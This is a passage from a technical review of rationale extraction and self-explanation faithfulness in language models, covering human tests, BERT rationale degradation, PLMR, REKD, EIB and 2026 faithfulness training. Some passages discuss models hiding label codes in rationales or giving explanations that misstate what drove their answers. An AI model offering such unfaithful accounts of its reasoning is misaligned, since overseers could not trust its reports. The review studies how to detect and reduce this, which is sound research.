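Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which hidden label meant "surgeon", and it beat every real explanation method. A rationale that encodes the label could help an observer in the same way. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names and testing more often on the classifier's errors.

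Tests with people avoid some of these shortcuts. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human and automated observers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead trains a model with the classifier's architecture as the observer, and justifies this choice with earlier evidence that scores from such observers correlate with human ratings.

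### Short and long rationales

In earlier human tests, people guessed labels from complements or radiologists ranked selections, but neither test compared selections of different lengths. Shen and colleagues compared lengths using film reviews. Their system can select any chosen share of a text, and they used it to extract 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words from 100 reviews it had classified correctly. They also selected random words at each length for comparison. Crowd workers saw only the selected words and guessed the sentiment of the whole review, and no worker saw the same review twice.

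At the 10% length, the workers were right 61% of the time with the rationales and 63% with random words. The table shows their F1 scores at the longer lengths.

| Share of text | Negative: rationale | Negative: random | Positive: rationale | Positive: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

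The advantage over random words was largest at 40%, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the benefit to readers levels off around there. Earlier work on the same reviews mostly selected 10% to 30%. One reason short rationales fail may be that they lack context. For example, a selector can pick "life-affirming" without the "not" before it.

Whether the text is unbroken may matter as much as its length. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who judged random passages covering 30% of a film review seem to have done better than Shen and colleagues' workers did with selected words making up the same share. The studies used different reviews and workers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

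Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the workers could succeed by recognising the true sentiment. The study therefore shows how much of a text people need to judge a review, but not how much they need to predict the model's behaviour on another review.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closer to that question, though its observer is a language model. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method ranked the sentences and words that had influenced each answer. The observer then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Showing the observer the most influential sentence raised the share of exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, while showing it the most influential word changed the share by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. With three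 sentences instead of one, the average gain rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points. But the benefits of highlights didn't carry over reliably when Hong and Roth trained a smaller model on the explanations instead of showing them to an observer.

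## Does the approach carry over to large language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small systems. Many use a GRU, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, and others use BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. Large language models have billions. One might expect a stronger network to find better evidence, but replacing a GRU with BERT often makes the rationales worse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* gives these F1 scores against human highlights for smell in short beer reviews:

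| Method | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-network | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| INVRAT | 44.1 | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| Shared encoder | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |

A deeper GRU helped all three methods, while BERT hurt them all. The BERT scores come from another group's paper, but the researchers trained the GRUs on the same filtered reviews. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop with the shared encoder, which scored between 50.8 and 64.2 on the three beer aspects with a GRU but only between 26.4 and 34.8 with BERT. (Their BERT runs also left out the penalty on breaks.)

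This problem did not show up in the accuracy scores. In a separate test on smell, with 20% of the words selected, the two-network scheme was 82% accurate with BERT and 78% accurate with a GRU.

### Why BERT does worse

BERT is a transformer, so attention at each layer updates a token's vector with information from all the other tokens. After several layers, the vector for a comma can hold information about the whole review. The generator can therefore predict the label more easily before selecting anything, but it has more difficulty separating the evidence from the words around it. A stronger predictor can also learn subtler codes, such as a particular combination of articles and pronouns.

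The 2025 study attributes the problem to the similarity of the token vectors, which it calls homogeneity. Its measure is the variance of each vector dimension across the tokens of a text, summed over all dimensions. In hotel reviews, this sum was much smaller at the last layer than at earlier ones for BERT and two related models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. However, the sum depends on the scale of the vectors. Halving every vector would divide it by four without making the tokens any harder to tell apart. A plot of attention weights, which also converge in the last layers, supports the diagnosis without this scale problem.

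They also counted "failures", in which the prediction is correct but the rationale recovers few of the words people marked, and many of the selected tokens are punctuation or function words such as articles and prepositions. When a failure was defined as recovering at most 20% of the marked words and selecting at least 30% function words or punctuation, 47.7% of BERT's test reviews were failures. Raising the 30% threshold to 50% reduced the figure to 12.4%. The 30% threshold is lenient, since four of the seven tokens in "with a white head on top." are function words or punctuation, so the 12.4% figure is better evidence of meaningless selections.

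In another test, classifiers trained on appearance had to predict the labels for smell and palate, and BERT did better than a GRU that was equally good on appearance. This may only show that BERT generalises well enough to recognise criticism of a smell after training on appearance, though they infer that BERT is more affected by correlations between aspects. In their printed example, BERT gives different answers for the three aspects of one review, so it presumably used a different passage each time.

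### Selecting in the middle of the network

Their remedy, PLMR, splits a single pretrained model into a generator and a predictor. In the 12-layer BERT-base, it works as follows:

1. The first five layers process the whole text.
2. The sixth and seventh layers each score the tokens and set the vectors of the least relevant ones to zero. A token that the sixth layer removes can't return, and the tokens that remain after the seventh form the rationale.
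3. The last five layers predict the label.

The generator therefore selects before the token vectors become too similar, and the removed tokens stop influencing the others. During training, the predictor also classifies the full text, and the loss is

L_rationale + L_full + λ × h(L_rationale − L_full) + penalties on length and breaks

where h is an increasing function. The idea is to keep the predictor from adapting to bad rationales. The paper suggests h(x) = x or an exponential, and sets λ to 1. With h(x) = x, the two full-text terms cancel and leave only twice the rationale loss, so the full text can help only if h is something else, such as the exponential.

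The table gives F1 on short beer reviews with BERT and about 10% of the words selected.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-network | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Best earlier BERT method in the comparison | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the new generator. PLMR also did better than methods that use a GRU. With about 20% of the words selected, it scored 89.0, 81.9 and 55.8 on the three aspects, while the minimum conditional dependence method (MCD) scored 82.3, 72.8 and 50.5. BERT can therefore produce better rationales than a GRU, but larger models were not clearly better still. On appearance, three 12-layer models scored between 87.5 and 89.1, and their 24-layer versions scored between 88.3 and 89.3.

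The design may not produce faithful rationales. The paper defines the rationale as a set of selected words, but the mask also multiplies the vectors inside the network. If the last five layers receive vectors from the seventh layer, each selected vector already holds information about words outside the rationale, so the mask no longer restricts the predictor to the selected words. Higher overlap with human highlights doesn't rule this out.

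### Learning from a larger rationale model

Dai and Goebel avoid this problem by masking the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any mixing. Their concern is that small networks struggle to learn rationales at all. The generator needs a good predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. Their method, REKD, trains a small "student" system with help from a larger "teacher" that has already learned both. The student minimises

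0.3 × its own loss + 0.7 × [0.5 × Σ KL(teacher's selection ‖ student's selection) + τ² × KL(teacher's prediction ‖ student's prediction)]

The sum runs over the tokens, and τ is the Gumbel-Softmax temperature. As τ falls, the selections the student learns from change from soft to nearly binary.

Dai and Goebel tested REKD on IMDB reviews, with about 10% of the tokens selected, and on images, with about 15% of the patches selected. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. For CIFAR-100, they used the 20 broad classes.

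| Data | Student | Full input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB | BERT-mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

The teacher's selections matter far more than its predictions. On CIFAR-10, ViT-small, a transformer for images, reached 96.7% when it learned only the selections, but 70.2% when it learned only the predictions, which is worse than with no teacher. A student that learned from another system of its own size reached 91.1%, so more stable training explains only a small part of the gain.

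On film reviews, the students with a teacher even beat classifiers of the same size that read the full text. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher passes on predictive patterns that those classifiers missed. But the full-text classifiers had no teacher, and learning from a larger model's predictions might have improved them too.

In these experiments, larger networks lost less accuracy when they had to use a rationale. BERT-base lost 0.2 points on film reviews, compared with 1.4 for BERT-mini. This seems to contradict the finding that BERT makes rationales worse, but the two papers measure different things, and both a code and real evidence can raise accuracy. Dai and Goebel reject overlap with human highlights as an objective standard because a faithful rationale may expose a bias in the data, such as a hospital's name that predicts cancer. They argue that a validated teacher leaves the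 student less freedom to invent a code. But a teacher that uses a code could teach it to the student, and their experiments don't test for this. The largest text model they use is BERT-base.

### A comparison with Llama

Liu and colleagues compared their attack-based method, A2I, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They tested Llama with a prompt containing one positive and one negative review, along with their labels and rationales. They also tested it after fine-tuning on labels alone, since A2I trains without human rationales too. Llama had to output the label followed by the passage that supported it.

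The table compares F1 scores with those of the shared-encoder version of A2I, which uses GRUs and selects about 10% of the words. The last column can be calculated from Llama's precision, its recall, and the share of text that annotators marked.

| Dataset | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | A2I | Share selected by fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 | 10% |
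| Beer: smell | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 11% |
| Beer: palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 | 9% |
| Hotel: location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 | 6% |
| Hotel: service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 6% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 | 5% |

A2I scores higher on three datasets, and the better version of Llama scores higher on the other three. The small system is therefore competitive, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Liu and colleagues didn't limit the length of Llama's rationales because they consider language models bad at counting. On beer reviews, the fine-tuned model happened to select about as much text as A2I, so those results are comparable. On hotel reviews it selected only about half as much, which limited its recall. A2I also reached 82.7 on appearance when it selected 20% of the words, but Llama wasn't given a similar test with a longer selection.

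The low scores with two examples may reflect a misunderstanding of the task. In one printed case, the question was about a beer's appearance, but Llama described the overall tone of the review and quoted praise of the taste. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 extract the quoted phrases and scored those. They don't report Llama's accuracy because about half of the fine-tuned model's responses on two hotel datasets contained no explicit label.

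The test used the smallest version of Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 would select, especially with clear instructions about the aspect and the length. A2I's predictor also receives only the selected words, so its prediction can depend only on them, while Llama reads the whole review and can quote a passage that had no effect on its answer.

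A generator could restore the mask by selecting words and passing only those to a language model. But the language model might also use information from its training data. Given only a film's title, it might base its prediction on what critics wrote about the film, so the title would be the rationale even though the evidence was in the training data. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that such models may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed.

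### Compressing a written explanation

Research on explanations has moved from highlights towards free text and step-by-step reasoning, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, apply the bottleneck to explanations of this kind. Their method, EIB, starts from an explanation that a language model has written, which is often long and repetitive, and rewrites it:

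1. OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, receives a question with its answer and writes an explanation x.
2. A small language model, GPT-2, turns this explanation into 12 vectors, one for each of its layers.
3. A "refiner" adds noise to these vectors to produce a compressed version t.
4. Another GPT-2 learns to predict the question and answer, together called z, from t.
5. A generator writes the new explanation x′ from t, x and z.

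The training loss is

β × I(x;t) − I(t;z) − log p(x′ | t, x, z)

In the earlier methods, the bottleneck limits how much information the rationale contains about the input text. Here it limits how much information a set of vectors contains about the first explanation, and the question and answer replace the label. The input to the original decision is not compressed.

Even the limit on the explanation is loose. The generator receives x and z directly, so it can recover anything t has lost. The penalty is also small. With β at 0.0001, keeping 1,000 nats of information about the first explanation adds only 0.1 to the loss.

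EIB still makes explanations shorter. Li and colleagues trained it on human explanations that they had damaged, for example by repeating phrases, adding irrelevant sentences or inserting negations, and the generator learned to restore the originals. They then tested it on two tasks that it had not trained on. On questions of common sense, explanations chosen from several that OPT had written averaged 27.2 words, and EIB reduced them to 16.6. The same system without the two bottleneck terms reduced them to 23.2, so learning to repair damaged text explains part of the effect and the bottleneck terms account for the rest. Three crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 3:

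| Task and criterion | OPT | OPT with EIB | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense: conciseness | 1.73 | 2.59 | 2.60 |
| Common sense: sufficiency | 2.02 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| e-SNLI: conciseness | 1.23 | 2.22 | 2.88 |
| e-SNLI: sufficiency | 1.85 | 2.09 | 2.79 |

Sufficiency here means that people think the explanation shows why the answer fits the question. It improved much less than conciseness did.

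Rewriting can also add claims. In one example, which Li and colleagues present as a success, the text says that a Latin celebration has brought visitors to a city, and EIB's version adds that "People gather at the city's main square." A mask can't add a statement like this, because it can only select words from the text.

The larger problem is that these explanations don't describe any model's decision. OPT receives the answer along with the question, so it doesn't have to work out the answer it justifies. Even if it had chosen the answer itself, a written explanation wouldn't limit what it had read. A model could reject a beer because of the brewery's name and then write that the beer looked cloudy. To establish that the cloudiness mattered, someone would have to change the review and check whether the answer changed.

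### Can a model report on itself?

*From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that language models can explain their own decisions, because they generate explanations the same way as any other text and have no separate record of how they reached the answer. Other evidence suggests that they have at least some access to how they reach their answers. The small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations held even in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models explained their own internal features, and the effects of removing parts of their input, better than other models trained for the same task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews results on both sides. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their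 internal activity, but in one study they predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

### Training against changes to the input

Two papers from 2026 train models to explain themselves by using their response to altered inputs, in place of a critic network. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use reinforcement learning:

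1. The model answers a question, such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and chooses "to be helpful".
2. The researchers insert a word or a hint. If Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may choose "to take credit" instead.
3. The model explains its new answer.
4. It earns a reward of 1 if it mentions the insertion and the insertion changed its answer, or if it does neither. Otherwise the reward is 0.

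Half of the training examples contain an insertion that changed the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion gets only 0.5 on average.

The main score is the correlation between whether an insertion is influential and whether the model's output mentions it. If the output mentions 40 of 50 influential insertions and 10 of 50 others, the correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10)/2,500 = 0.6. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored close to zero. Training raised the scores to as much as 0.664 on new examples from the same datasets and 0.691 on other datasets. Transfer between types of insertion was weaker. After training only on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no transfer.

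The reward depends on how the model behaves when the input changes, so an explanation can't earn it just by sounding convincing. But the test only checks whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so a claim that "secretly" had no effect would still count as a mention. Cheah and colleagues found no significant increase in copying from the prompt. They also warn that they measured influence on the model before training. If training changes the model's answers, the old labels may no longer be correct, and some of the gain could come from the answers moving towards those labels.

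Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, study this problem of outdated labels. They train Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as how its answer would change without a hint. The correct responses come from the original model's behaviour, and the loss is

cross-entropy of the explanation + λ × KL(original model's answers ‖ current model's answers)

The second term keeps the model's behaviour close to the original, but some answers still change. When the correct explanation differed between the original and the trained model, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements about Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

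Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity between pairs of inputs. The resulting changes in the model's answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the explanation uses some of the same internal information as the answer, which a test of outputs alone couldn't show.

Outdated labels may therefore be less harmful than Cheah and colleagues fear, if training doesn't change behaviour much. But both methods require someone to choose what to vary. Guo and colleagues' model receives a question that already names the hint, and Cheah and colleagues' reward covers only the inserted phrase. Neither method would directly penalise a model for failing to mention a brewery's name that nobody had thought to change.
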